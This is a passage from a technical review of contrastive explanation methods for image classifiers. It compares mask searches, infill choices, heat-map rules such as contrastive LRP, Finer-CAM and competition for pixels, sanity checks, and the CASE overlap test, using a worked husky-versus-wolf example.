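*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) starts from formal definitions of causes. Each pixel is either visible or replaced by a masking value. An explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the original label when all the others are masked, with no smaller part of the set able to do the same. Finding exact explanations is intractable, so the paper's program, ReX, approximates them by ranking pixels by their causal influence. Its explanations average 3% to 5% of the picture. The definition depends only on whether the label stays the same, so it doesn't distinguish a husky at 0.867 from a husky at 0.725.

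Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, also consider the classifier's confidence and the effect of removing pixels. A set of pixels is sufficient if it gives the original label on its own, necessary if masking it changes the label, and complete if it is both. They look for a complete set that gives the same confidence as the full image, and call the extra pixels needed to match that confidence adjustment pixels. Finally, they classify the image with the complete set masked and call the result the inverse classification.

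These definitions fit the husky picture well, if a tie does not count as a change of label. The face alone is sufficient, and so is the collar alone. Husky loses only when both are removed, so together they form the complete set, with a confidence of 0.867. The remaining snow has the inverse classification "wolf". It is also the adjustment, since adding it brings the confidence back to 0.725. The explanation therefore identifies the competing evidence separately instead of treating it as background.

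Kelly and Chockler found a similar pattern in a photograph of a washbasin, which the network labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set gave the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. The complete set gave 0.757, higher than the full photograph, and removing it changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, with 82% of the photograph visible.

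Shown alone, however, the adjustment pixels also produced the answer "washbasin", so they are not simply evidence for another label. In a linear classifier with a neutral infill, a region that favours washbasin over every other label would always raise washbasin's probability. The lower score must therefore come from interactions within the network or from the infill. The procedure also partly explains why the search finds pixels that lower the score. When the confidence is too high, the search adds pixels of low or zero importance until the score falls to the original value.

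The tests covered three networks and three collections of pictures, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. On average across these, the sufficient sets found by ReX took up about 4% of the picture, but reproducing the original confidence took about 53%. When the search started from the pixel rankings of Grad-CAM and LIME instead, reproducing the confidence took 59% and 54%, respectively. A few pixels can therefore be enough to produce the label, but the confidence depends on a large part of the picture, some of which may support competing classes.

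The inverse classification was often closely related to the original label. After the complete set of pixels was removed, the network relabelled one photograph of a colobus monkey as a guenon, another monkey, and a ladybug as a leaf beetle. In such cases the removed pixels are a good candidate for what separated the two labels. In others the new label explains little, as when a picture that the network had wrongly labelled "ox" became "moped".

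A small set of pixels from the ladybug photograph was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding another 10 or 20 changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Here, a classifier is called monotonic if uncovering more of a picture never changes a label that part of the picture was enough to produce. Competing evidence strong enough to change the label violates this condition. Formal methods often assume monotonicity because it makes explanations much easier to compute. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) assumes it for the last stage of its networks, with some experimental support, which reduces an exponential number of checks to one. Where the assumption holds, competing concepts can lower the classifier's confidence but cannot change the label.

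Formal work also uses the word "contrastive" differently from Lipton and Miller. In the definitions that Canizales and colleagues use, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction when changed, with all others fixed. It shows how the label could have been different, without specifying a particular foil, so it is closer to deletion than to an explanation of why the label is husky rather than wolf. If the only possible change is to erase a region, the contrastive explanation of husky consists of the face and the collar, not the snow.

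The formal version is more useful for explaining mistakes. If the classifier had called the husky a wolf, a minimal set of pixels whose removal changed the label to "husky" would consist of evidence for the wrong label. Canizales and colleagues apply this approach to concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels, to find which ones to erase so that misclassified pictures get the right label.

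### The truck's bumper

One of Fong and Vedaldi's test photographs, of a truck, may contain evidence for a competing class. The network gave the truck label a probability of 0.717. An earlier heat-map method designed to contrast classes had highlighted the back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability rose to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their own mask, which had picked out the upper half of the truck, lowered the probability considerably.

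The combined probability of all the other labels fell from 0.283 to 0.150, so the odds in favour of truck rose from about 2.5:1 to 5.7:1. Like the snow, the bumper may have been evidence for a competing label. ImageNet has labels for several kinds of truck and van, and a bumper could suit one of the others better. Blurring it would then have removed that evidence.

The blur may also have caused the rise, if the network treats a smooth patch as evidence of a truck. The truck's probability alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to list the labels that lost probability, and to repeat the test with grey, noise and generated infill. If the same competitor lost probability each time, the first reading would be much more likely. Fong and Vedaldi checked their own masks in a similar way on 5,000 pictures, and found that regions chosen with blur also suppressed the label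 when they used noise or a constant colour. For the bumper they report only the blur, and they use the result to argue that the earlier heat map had marked the wrong region.

A larger experiment in the same paper comes closer to deliberately removing evidence for a competing class. It used adversarial images, which carry faint noise designed to make a network choose a wrong label. Fong and Vedaldi ran deletion against the wrong label. This returned the network's original label to first place in 41% of 5,000 images and to the top five in all of them. The wrong label competes with the right one, so weakening its support lets the right one recover. But blurring also smooths out fine noise wherever it falls, so some of the recovery may be due to that rather than to the choice of region.

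### When the infill creates evidence

Dabkowski and Gal's example of misleading infill is a green patch, which may suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. A search can also exploit the mask's outline. Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that made the network lose the label without removing the object. One was supposed to delete a cup but drew swirls along its rim. The other put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole that it should have removed.

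Chang and colleagues saw more of these artefacts with deletion than with preservation, especially when they filled the masked area with a plain average colour. They suspect that deletion is an easier task, because a mask can lower one label's probability by raising that of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Preservation has to keep the probability of one particular class high, which is harder to do by accident. If they are right, a deletion mask may mark places where it is easy to create evidence for other classes, rather than places that supported the chosen label. They used preservation for the rest of their experiments.

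FIDO is also meant to make the infill more natural. It assigns each pixel a probability of staying, draws random masks from these probabilities and fills the gaps with a generative model, a network trained to complete pictures from the visible part. Chang and colleagues compared two such models and an average of nearby pixels with three simpler infills: the average colour, blur and random colour. When they hid random pixels in 1,000 pictures, the generative models kept the correct label's probability higher than the other infills did. On 1,971 pictures, the better of the two models also gave the masks with the smallest share of pixels outside the object's bounding box.

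FIDO's masks were also compact. In a test on 1,533 pictures, removing its top pixels lowered the log-odds faster than removing those chosen by the other methods. The test used the same generative model to fill the gaps, which may have favoured FIDO, but the other generative model and the local average also did better than the simple infills. The best model was worse at locating whole objects, with an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 50.8% to 53.1% for the simple infills. Chang and colleagues had not expected small masks to match large boxes drawn by people, and some of the masks included useful context, such as the net around a fish.

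Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, object that preservation is the wrong task for a generative model. Such a model learns to fill a hole from its surroundings, but preservation leaves only an isolated object, so the model has to generate the whole background. In tests with bird photographs, the model pasted feathers and beaks into the background under preservation, whereas under deletion it replaced the bird with plausible scenery. Extra feathers are also a problem for explaining a choice between two birds, because they can add evidence for either one.

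Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion method scored better than FIDO on all their accuracy measures. They also changed the search procedure, so this doesn't show which objective is better. With ordinary blur, their method had a 24.4% error in locating objects, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. Replacing the blur with generative infill lowered their error only to 24.0%.

Their tests of the simple infills are more informative. They cut 1,000 birds out of photographs and filled the holes in different ways. A classifier still recognised the species in 26.4% of the pictures filled with blur, 13.3% with grey and 8.9% with generated scenery. With random noise, which looks the least natural, the figure was only 4.4%. A more realistic infill therefore does not necessarily remove more of the old evidence.

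Blur is a particular problem for the husky picture because blurred snow is still white. Dabkowski and Gal point out that blur removes little from scenes without fine detail, such as seashores. If the blur left 80% of the snow's contribution to each logit, preservation would raise husky to 0.761 instead of 0.867, and the snow would seem to matter less than it does.

Grey has the opposite fault, since it can introduce new evidence. LIME, a method that hides random patches of a picture, often fills them with grey. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the classifier gave about 20.5% of the resulting pictures one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With generated infill, the labels were spread almost evenly. In one picture, grey patches over the background reduced the probability of the label "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A search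 could wrongly identify such a background as essential evidence.

Wagner and colleagues prefer grey because the classifier's output favours no label when the whole picture is grey. The jigsaw puzzles show that this is not enough, because patches of a colour that favours no label by itself may still form a pattern that favours one.

SEAMS shows how much a mask can depend on its infill, even when nothing looks wrong. During the search, it fills the gaps with a heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same picture. For one photograph of a spaniel, the kept pixels gave the correct label a probability of 0.932 on a blurred background but 0.341 on a grey one. For a coucal, a bird, the probabilities were 1.000 and 0.261. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that a mask is sufficient only together with its background, which supplies broad shapes and colours that the mask does not mark.

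Invented evidence is most harmful in a search for a competing class, where the mask is supposed to show what the picture contains. Wagner and colleagues tested for it on 1,000 pictures by searching for masks that produced the label the network considered least likely. Without protection against invented evidence, and with no penalty on the size of the mask, the search succeeded every time on all four networks. One mask made a network classify a lizard as a limousine with a probability of 1, using faint structures unrelated to cars.

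Their defence lets each unit in the network respond to the edited picture at most as strongly as it did to the original, and with the same sign, so the mask can weaken features but cannot create them. With this rule, the search produced the absent label in 0.2% of the pictures on one network and in none on the other three. The rule might also block a genuine feature that the network detects only after something else is removed. In the husky picture, the rule would let a search for wolf keep the snow but would prevent it from turning the collar into a wolf's muzzle.

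## Heat-map rules that subtract or cross out competing evidence

A mask search may run the classifier hundreds of times on one picture, and the result depends on the infill. Heat-map rules avoid both problems. They compute maps for several labels, or for one label and its opposite, and combine them so that evidence for the other labels cancels out or disappears. But a heat map only predicts which pixels matter, so someone still has to change the pixels to check.

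### Subtracting a "not elephant" map

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, start at a label's output unit and pass a signal down through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its signal among the units that feed it. Unit j's share of the signal from unit i is

P(j | i) = a_j w_ji / Σ_m a_m w_mi

where a_j is the activity of unit j and w_ji is the weight of its connection to unit i. The sum covers only the connections with positive weights, and the method ignores the rest. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the resulting map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra.

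To fix this, they add an imaginary "not elephant" unit, which has the elephant unit's weights with the signs reversed. They subtract its shares from the elephant unit's shares, pass the difference down through the remaining layers, and set negative values in the final map to zero. The whole calculation takes one backward pass.

They tested the maps with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies on the named object. On difficult pictures from PASCAL VOC, where the object is small and at least one other kind of object is present, the subtraction raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3%. The best competing method reached 61.9%. But in a separate test of outlining whole objects on ImageNet, the subtraction raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the new maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object. This is a drawback for locating objects,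 but not necessarily for explaining a classifier's choice.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried the subtraction with other methods. When they mapped gradient size, the elephant and "not elephant" maps were identical, so subtracting one from the other left zero everywhere. With class activation maps, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM, the two maps were exact opposites, so the subtraction didn't move the brightest point. The subtraction helps excitation backprop because that method discards negative connections, and the reversed unit restores them.

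The rule therefore uses only the elephant unit's weights and ignores the zebra's. In the husky example, no region lowers the husky logit, so the "not husky" unit has no positive connections and its map is empty. Subtracting it changes nothing, and the snow still counts as evidence for husky. The rule better suits the classifiers in the Pointing Game, which make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. An image can receive both the elephant and zebra labels, so the only alternative to "elephant" is "not elephant". When a classifier must choose one label, the alternative to husky is usually a particular label such as wolf. The rule is also the method that highlighted the bumper in Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck.

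### A penalty for every other label

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network. It starts with the target's logit and divides it among the units below, usually by the same proportional rule, until every pixel has a share. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP's maps hardly depended on the label. The maps for a network's top three labels looked almost the same as a map for ten labels drawn at random from its top hundred. They argue that this is because only active units can pass relevance down to the pixels, and the same units are active whichever label the map explains.

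Their contrastive version gives all the other labels an equal penalty. With n labels, the starting values are

R_t = z_t for the target, and R_k = −z_t / (n − 1) for every other label

The rule passes these values down to the pixels, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. This resembles subtracting the average over all competing classes, which barely changed the bird maps that Wang and Wang tested. The two probably differ because this version of LRP ignores negative weights. The other labels' contributions then cannot cancel each other, so their average still contains the edges and outlines that nearly every label responds to.

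Gu and colleagues tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet pictures by covering a small patch around the brightest point with average pixel values. On AlexNet, an early image network, the correct label's score fell by 0.209 with the equal penalty and by 0.162 with ordinary LRP. On the deeper VGG16, the drops were much closer, at 0.384 and 0.371. Guided backpropagation, another heat-map method, produced the largest drop on VGG16, 0.448, even though its maps barely depend on the label. The test therefore measures how well a map finds the object and reveals little about why the network chose one label over a similar one. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look alike.

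Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show how an equal penalty can go wrong. In their toy network with three labels, one hidden unit strongly supports the target. The penalties from the other two labels both flow back to this unit and cancel its relevance, so the map credits the wrong input. Their version sets the penalties according to the probabilities:

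R_t = p_t(1 − p_t) for the target, and R_k = −p_t p_k for every other label

These rates come from the softmax gradient, so a likely competitor gets a larger penalty than an unlikely one. For a photograph labelled "spider web", the new map removed almost all of the spider.

Iwana and colleagues tested their new maps on VGG16 by covering the brightest patch. This lowered the correct label's probability more with the new maps than with either earlier version of LRP. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better for larger patches. When they repeated the test for the second-ranked label, the new maps did best at every patch size. Covering the patch that ordinary LRP marked brightest raised that label's probability, probably because the patch lay on the first label's object. The new maps were poor when the object filled the picture or was only a minor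 part of it, as with some chocolate sauce.

The finished map does not match the weighted contrast, even though these starting values do. In the husky example, husky starts with 0.199 and wolf with −0.193. The proportional rule then gives the face two thirds of husky's value and four sevenths of wolf's. After the subtraction, the face has 0.022 and the collar 0.044, so the collar looks twice as important, although the two are about equal in the weighted contrast. The error arises because the rule divides up each label's starting value without regard to the size of that label's logit. Multiplying each starting value by the label's logit would recover the weighted contrast in this example.

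### Naming the alternative

The rules so far compare the target with all the other labels at once. Prabhushankar and colleagues, whose spoonbill map highlighted the neck, let the user name the foil. They calculate the loss that the network would incur in training if the foil Q were the correct label, and use the gradients of this loss as the weights in Grad-CAM. For a classifier, the loss is −log p_Q, and its gradient is

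Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_Q

When the network is almost certain of its choice P, this is close to the gradient of the logit margin between P and Q. When it is less certain, the first term also includes evidence for other labels. For "why husky rather than wolf?", the formula gives 0.71 for the face, −0.74 for the snow and 0.73 for the collar, nearly the same pattern as the margin. For "why husky rather than cat?", it gives 0.76 for the snow and 0.73 for the collar, although the collar adds twice as much as the snow to husky's lead over cat. The snow's value is too high because the formula also counts its support for wolf as evidence against cat.

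A user can name the predicted label as its own foil. The gradient then points in the opposite direction to the weighted contrast, so the map highlights whatever keeps the network from being more certain. In the husky example, the snow gets 0.26, while the face and the collar are both negative. Prabhushankar and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network had labelled "bull mastiff", and the map highlighted the cat. Few other heat maps directly show competing evidence. Their paper presents only examples, with no scored comparison against other methods, so it is unclear how often the maps pick out the right feature.

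Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use a simpler formula. They replace the weight α that Grad-CAM gives each feature map for the target with

α(target) − γ α(similar label)

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and with γ = 1 it explains the logit margin. The default is 0.6, and the method averages the comparisons with three similar labels before it sets negative values to zero. For a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM highlighted the blue body, which also suggests a similar bird called the grandala. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings, where the two species differ in colour.

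Their main measure compares how far the probabilities of the target and the most similar label fall when they mask the top 5% of pixels. On a collection of 525 bird species, the target's probability fell by 0.174 more than the other label's with Grad-CAM, and by 0.192 more with Finer-CAM. Finer-CAM's difference rose to 0.198 when the target was compared with only the second most likely label, but they note that this comparison directly optimises the measure. With only the fourth most likely label, the difference was 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM's, so the improvement depends on choosing a relevant competitor.

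In the husky example with wolf as the similar label, the default setting of γ = 0.6 gives 1.8 for the face, −0.4 for the snow and 1 for the collar, and the final step sets the snow to zero. With γ below one third, the snow would still appear as evidence for husky. Values of γ below 1 also leave some shared evidence in the map. Suppose again that the snow adds an extra 5 to every logit. At γ = 0.6, its score becomes 5.5 − 0.6 × 6.5 = 1.6, so the snow looks almost as important as the face. At γ = 1, the extra 5 cancels and the score is −1, as before. Zhang, Gu and colleagues got their best results at γ = 0.8, so keeping a little shared evidence may help on their measure, but it brings back part of the problem with single-logit maps.

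### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, cross out pixels instead of subtracting one map from another. They noticed the problem in maps of a handwritten 3, where the digit was clearly visible for every label, including 5 and 7, because each map picked up the edges in the picture whether or not they mattered to that label.

Their method starts from gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the label's logit changes with that pixel. It calculates this score for every label and then applies two rules:

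- If a pixel's score for the target is positive, keep it only if no other label has a higher score for that pixel.
- If a pixel's score for the target is negative, keep it only if no other label has a lower score for that pixel.

Every other pixel gets zero. The pixels that remain keep their original scores for the target, without any subtraction.

In the husky example, the face scores 3 for husky, 2 for wolf and 0 for cat, so it stays in the husky map with a score of 3. The collar also stays, with a score of 1. The snow scores 0.5 for husky but 1.5 for wolf, so its score in the map drops to 0.

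Comparing scores across labels makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Gupta and Arora rely on a property called completeness, which means that a label's pixel scores add up to its logit. Each score is then a "vote" measured in units of the logit. They prove completeness for networks without constant terms whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the input of such a network by λ multiplies each logit by λ as well, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ, at λ = 1, gives

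x · ∇f(x) = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the pixel scores. Most networks have constant terms, but the sums were still roughly proportional to the logits for one randomly chosen picture on VGG-19. Gupta and Arora have no theory to explain this.

Completeness also supports their argument for crossing out the snow. A pixel that adds more to a losing label's logit than to the winner's must also make up a larger share of the loser's smaller total. The snow, for example, provides 0.5 of husky's 4.5 (11%) but 1.5 of wolf's 3.5 (43%). They conclude that such a pixel may be less relevant, or even irrelevant, to the winning label. Calling the snow irrelevant goes too far, because it affects the odds between husky and wolf. Completeness makes the scores comparable, but it does not prove that a pixel is irrelevant to one label because it scores higher for another.

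The positive rule also becomes stricter as the list of labels grows. Suppose the classifier has a fourth label, malamute, and the face adds 3.1 to its logit while the other regions add nothing. Husky still wins easily, with 4.5 against 3.1, but the face now scores 0.1 higher for malamute than for husky. The rule therefore removes the face from the husky map, despite its score of 3, and leaves only the collar. With many similar breeds on the list, the rule could remove every part of the dog's body from the husky map because each part scores higher for a different breed.

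The negative rule has a similar problem. Suppose a region lowers the husky logit by 1 and raises the wolf logit by 2. With only these two labels, the husky map shows the region as −1, which usefully marks it as competing evidence. If a third label has a score below −1 there, the region disappears from the husky map.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025) makes the competition less abrupt. At each pixel, the method divides the selected labels' scores by 0.1 and applies a softmax, which gives each label a share. It then multiplies the target's score by its share, and sets it to zero only if the share is not clearly above an equal split. In the malamute example, with the largest contribution scaled to 1, husky gets about 41% of the face. An equal split among four labels would be 25%, so the face stays in the map but is fainter. Walter and colleagues want to keep such shared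 features because the network uses them too, and object that plain subtraction loses them.

The paper reports improvements for 18 heat-map methods on 7 kinds of network, in some cases a doubling. Its first version, *Now you see me!* (2025), gives more detail for some of them. On grids of four photographs, the share of the heat in the correct quarter rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation. The rule received the four correct labels, which specified exactly which competitors to use. On ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, the gains were much smaller, from 0.15 to 0.18 for Grad-CAM and from 0.15 to 0.22 for guided backpropagation. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the rule lowered Grad-CAM's score from 0.54 to 0.51 in a test that restores the most important pixels first and tracks the network's confidence.

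### Nearly blank maps from randomised networks

Gupta and Arora designed their rule to pass two sanity checks. The first replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Either change destroys what the network had learned about the labels, so a map that looks the same afterwards cannot explain what the network had learned.

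They applied the first check to VGG-19 with a photograph of a bird. Ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird after they randomised several blocks of layers. With competition, randomising any single layer left the map nearly blank. Adding competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much, but not all, of the bird. For the second check, they trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until its accuracy exceeded 98%. The ordinary map still showed the shape of a 3, but adding competition removed it.

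Gupta and Arora explain the blank maps with a simple model. The ordinary method fails the check because a picture multiplied by a random gradient still looks like the picture. If every label's gradient is random, each of the k labels is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel, so the target loses the pixel with probability 1 − 1/k. This calculation leaves out the rule for negative scores. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the target keeps close to 2/k of the pixels, half because its score is the highest positive one and half because its score is the lowest negative one. With ImageNet's thousand labels, that is still only about 0.2% of the map.

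This explanation is also the main objection to the test. With a thousand labels, a random map loses nearly all its pixels regardless of what they show, so the rule may pass only because too few pixels remain to form a picture. The digits are somewhat better evidence, because with ten labels a random map would keep about 20% of its pixels, perhaps enough to suggest a 3. A fairer comparison would delete the same share of pixels at random from the randomised network's ordinary map. If the bird disappeared there too, the blank map would be little evidence that the rule's choice of pixels mattered.

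The remaining question is why competition does not also blank the map of a trained network. By completeness, multiplying the target's gradient and the picture pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives the logit, so the two must be correlated. Gupta and Arora model both as random vectors of n numbers, under the condition that this sum is at least δ. On real data, they found δ between 0.1 and 0.2 for the chosen label, whereas two unrelated vectors of 10,000 numbers would typically give about 0.01.

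The model also includes a second label. Half of the n positions hold features that both labels respond to, and the other half hold unrelated features. The shared half contributes about δ/2 to the target's logit and δ/4 to the second label's. In simulations, a substantial part of the target's total remained in both halves after competition with the second label. The target's higher logit thus preserves part of its map, including some of the shared features.

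Gupta and Arora call their model simplistic because it has only two labels, whereas the blank maps come from competition among a thousand. They also say that labels may rarely compete for the same pixels. If each label concentrates its score on a fifth of the picture, two labels overlap on only 4% of it. But if the fifths for 999 other labels were placed independently, together they would cover practically every pixel. Real labels are not independent, so this doesn't prove that the map must disappear, but the two-label argument cannot simply be extended to ImageNet. Their maps of trained networks are better evidence, because they looked about as good as the ordinary ones, although Gupta and Arora judged this by eye and did not report how many pixels survived.

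Passing the check shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it marks the right pixels. For example, a rule could show the ordinary heat map when the network's top probability is above one half and a blank picture otherwise. This rule would probably pass, because a network with a randomised last layer rarely gives any of a thousand labels a probability that high, but it would add nothing to the ordinary map. Sarpong and Commey also describe the sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient.

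A failed check is also hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Integrated Gradients, for instance, fails when the test discards the signs of the scores but passes when the test keeps them. This problem with signs does not affect Gupta and Arora's result, because their maps went nearly blank with or without the signs. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the original conclusions about popular methods partly reflect the tasks used in the tests. Ordinary gradient times input may therefore be better than its failure suggests, which would weaken the case for adding competition.

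### Crossing out or keeping the sign

The next table applies the rules to the husky example, treating the three regions as direct inputs to the output layer. To make the patterns comparable, each row is scaled so that the collar's value is 1.

| Rule | Face | Snow | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit alone | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Subtracting a "not husky" unit | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP with equal penalties | 1.71 | 0 | 1 |
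| LRP with softmax penalties | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss gradient with wolf as the foil | 0.98 | −1.02 | 1 |
| Finer-CAM against wolf, γ = 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Competition for pixels | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed difference, husky minus wolf | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Four of the rules give the snow a zero, the same value blank sky would get, so they hide competing evidence as preservation masks do. The signed difference gives the snow −1 and the sky 0. Three of the four rules that hide the snow keep its negative value until the last step, so a program could display it in another colour. The fourth, competition for pixels, never calculates a difference, but running it for wolf as well would show the snow with a score of 1.5.

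Competition also leaves shared evidence in the regions that remain. It keeps the face's full husky score, including the 2 it also adds to wolf, so the face looks as dominant as it does on the ordinary husky map.

A map with the snow crossed out is simpler and may be enough for someone who only wants to see what favoured husky. It is less useful for finding out why the classifier nearly chose wolf, or why it made a mistake. If it had wrongly chosen wolf, the wolf map would omit the husky evidence that should have prevented the mistake.

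### Why these rules are heuristics

Wang and Wang proved which quantity the weighted contrast map explains, but the rules that cross out pixels have no comparable result. Completeness holds for the full map of one logit, but not after pixels are removed. For example, the husky's competition map adds up to 4, which is neither husky's logit of 4.5 nor its lead of 1 over wolf.

Crossed-out pixels can still affect the decision, as the malamute example shows. Competition crosses out the face because the face supports malamute slightly more than husky. Yet erasing the face lowers husky from a clear lead to a tie with wolf, at 1.5 each, while malamute falls to zero. The rule has therefore removed from the map a region that the classifier needed to choose husky.

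The theory behind the LRP variants is also uncertain. The usual derivation of LRP assumes that each unit's relevance equals its activity, which Gu and colleagues argue is true only in the last layer. Their contrastive version keeps LRP's rules for passing relevance down and changes only where the calculation starts. Contrastive LRP may still be good at separating a zebra from an elephant in different parts of a picture, which is easier than separating two labels that compete for the same animal. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) describes locating objects as the method's goal.

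Gupta and Arora leave open how best to combine the information from all the logits. They also tried the gradients of the softmax probabilities, which looked promising at first but did not produce good methods in their experiments. They do not say what went wrong. The gradients may have nearly vanished on confident predictions, a problem that using the log-odds would have avoided.

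## Testing whether the map changes when the label changes

If a map explains why a network chose husky over wolf, the map for wolf should look different. Researchers can check this by keeping the picture and the network fixed, making a map for each label and measuring how much the maps overlap. The randomised-weights test changes the network instead of the label, so a method can pass that test and still give every label the same map.

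### Five methods on four networks

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran this test on Grad-CAM and four related methods. For each network, they drew 1,000 random validation images and kept those it labelled correctly. They made one map for the most likely label and one for the second most likely, then selected the brightest 5% of pixels in each. The overlap is the share of these pixels that appear in both maps.

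They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pictures by how far their overlap lies from a chosen value. The null hypothesis was that the median overlap was at least 50%, and a method passed if the p-value was below 0.05. This standard is lenient because two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 5%. The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
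|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Half of the 20 combinations failed. Nine of the ten failures had a p-value of 1, so they were not near misses.

Every method passed on DenseNet, and did so again when Williamson and colleagues retrained it five times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, so the result was not due to one lucky training run. But it does depend on which layer supplies the map. They had used the last convolutional layer, where most classes activated fewer than 20 channels (internal feature maps), compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, four of the five methods failed.

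DenseNet's design suggests a simpler explanation than Williamson and colleagues' conclusion that the sparse layer holds more selective features. Each convolutional layer adds a few channels to a growing collection, and the classifier uses the whole collection. In this version, the last convolutional layer adds 32 of the 1,920 channels, so a map made from it leaves out most of the evidence that reaches the classifier. The normalisation layer contains all 1,920 channels, and when it replaces the convolutional layer in the table, 14 of the 20 combinations fail.

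### Accurate maps that fail

An accurate map can fail this test. In the husky picture, the face adds more than any other region to both the husky logit and the wolf logit, so accurate maps of the two logits would have the same brightest region and fail. Williamson and colleagues expect maps for unrelated labels, such as airplane and barbell, to differ more than maps for two breeds of dog. But their test always uses the top two labels, which are often closely related, like green lizard and American chameleon in one of their examples.

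The test is also coarse. Grad-CAM's map for a ResNet has only 7 by 7 cells before it is enlarged to the size of the picture, so the brightest 5% covers about two and a half cells. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the peak moves.

Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a program that drew a random map for each label would pass easily. So would any method that explains the winner by subtracting the runner-up's map from the winner's, and explains the runner-up by doing the reverse. The two results are exact opposites even if the original maps are noise.

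### Removing what the confused classes share

Williamson and colleagues propose a method, also called CASE, that passed on all four networks and on DenseNet's normalisation layer. It starts from the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the network's last feature maps, v_t. It then averages the same gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, according to its errors on a separate set of pictures. With v̄ for this average, CASE keeps

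v_t − (⟨v_t, v̄⟩ / ‖v̄‖²) v̄

The fraction measures how much of the target's gradient points in the same direction as the average, and the formula removes that shared part. CASE multiplies the rest by the feature maps and sets negative values to zero. Using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three made little difference.

In the husky example, with wolf as the only confused class, the fraction is 6.75 / 6.25 = 1.08. The face scores 3 − 1.08 × 2 = 0.84, the snow 0.5 − 1.08 × 1.5 = −1.12 and the collar 1. These scores are close to the 1, −1 and 1 that the logit margin gives, but the last step again hides the snow.

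The resemblance is partly luck, because the formula uses the direction of the competitor's gradient but ignores its size. Suppose the classifier also had a fox label that received a tenth of wolf's amount from every region. The snow would favour husky over fox, adding 0.5 to husky and 0.15 to fox. But comparing husky with fox would give the same map as comparing it with wolf, with the snow still at −1.12.

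The formula can also remove the best contrastive evidence. In a two-class network whose logits are exact opposites, everything that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. The two gradients lie along the same line, so CASE subtracts all of the target's gradient and returns a blank map, whereas the gradient of the difference between the logits would be twice the target's gradient.

Williamson and colleagues also covered each map's brightest pixels and measured the fall in the predicted label's probability. On ConvNeXt, the fall was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for AblationCAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169), but about the same as for ScoreCAM (0.206). On DenseNet and ResNet, the methods did not differ significantly. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147) produced larger falls than CASE (0.132), although both had failed the overlap test there. Williamson and colleagues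 suggest that pixels shared by several labels sometimes affect the network's confidence more than distinctive ones do.

### Masks for the wrong label

Mask searches need a similar test. A preservation mask keeps pixels that are enough on their own for the classifier to give a particular label. If the same search can also find a mask for a label the classifier rejected, the mask for the chosen label is weak evidence of why the classifier chose it.

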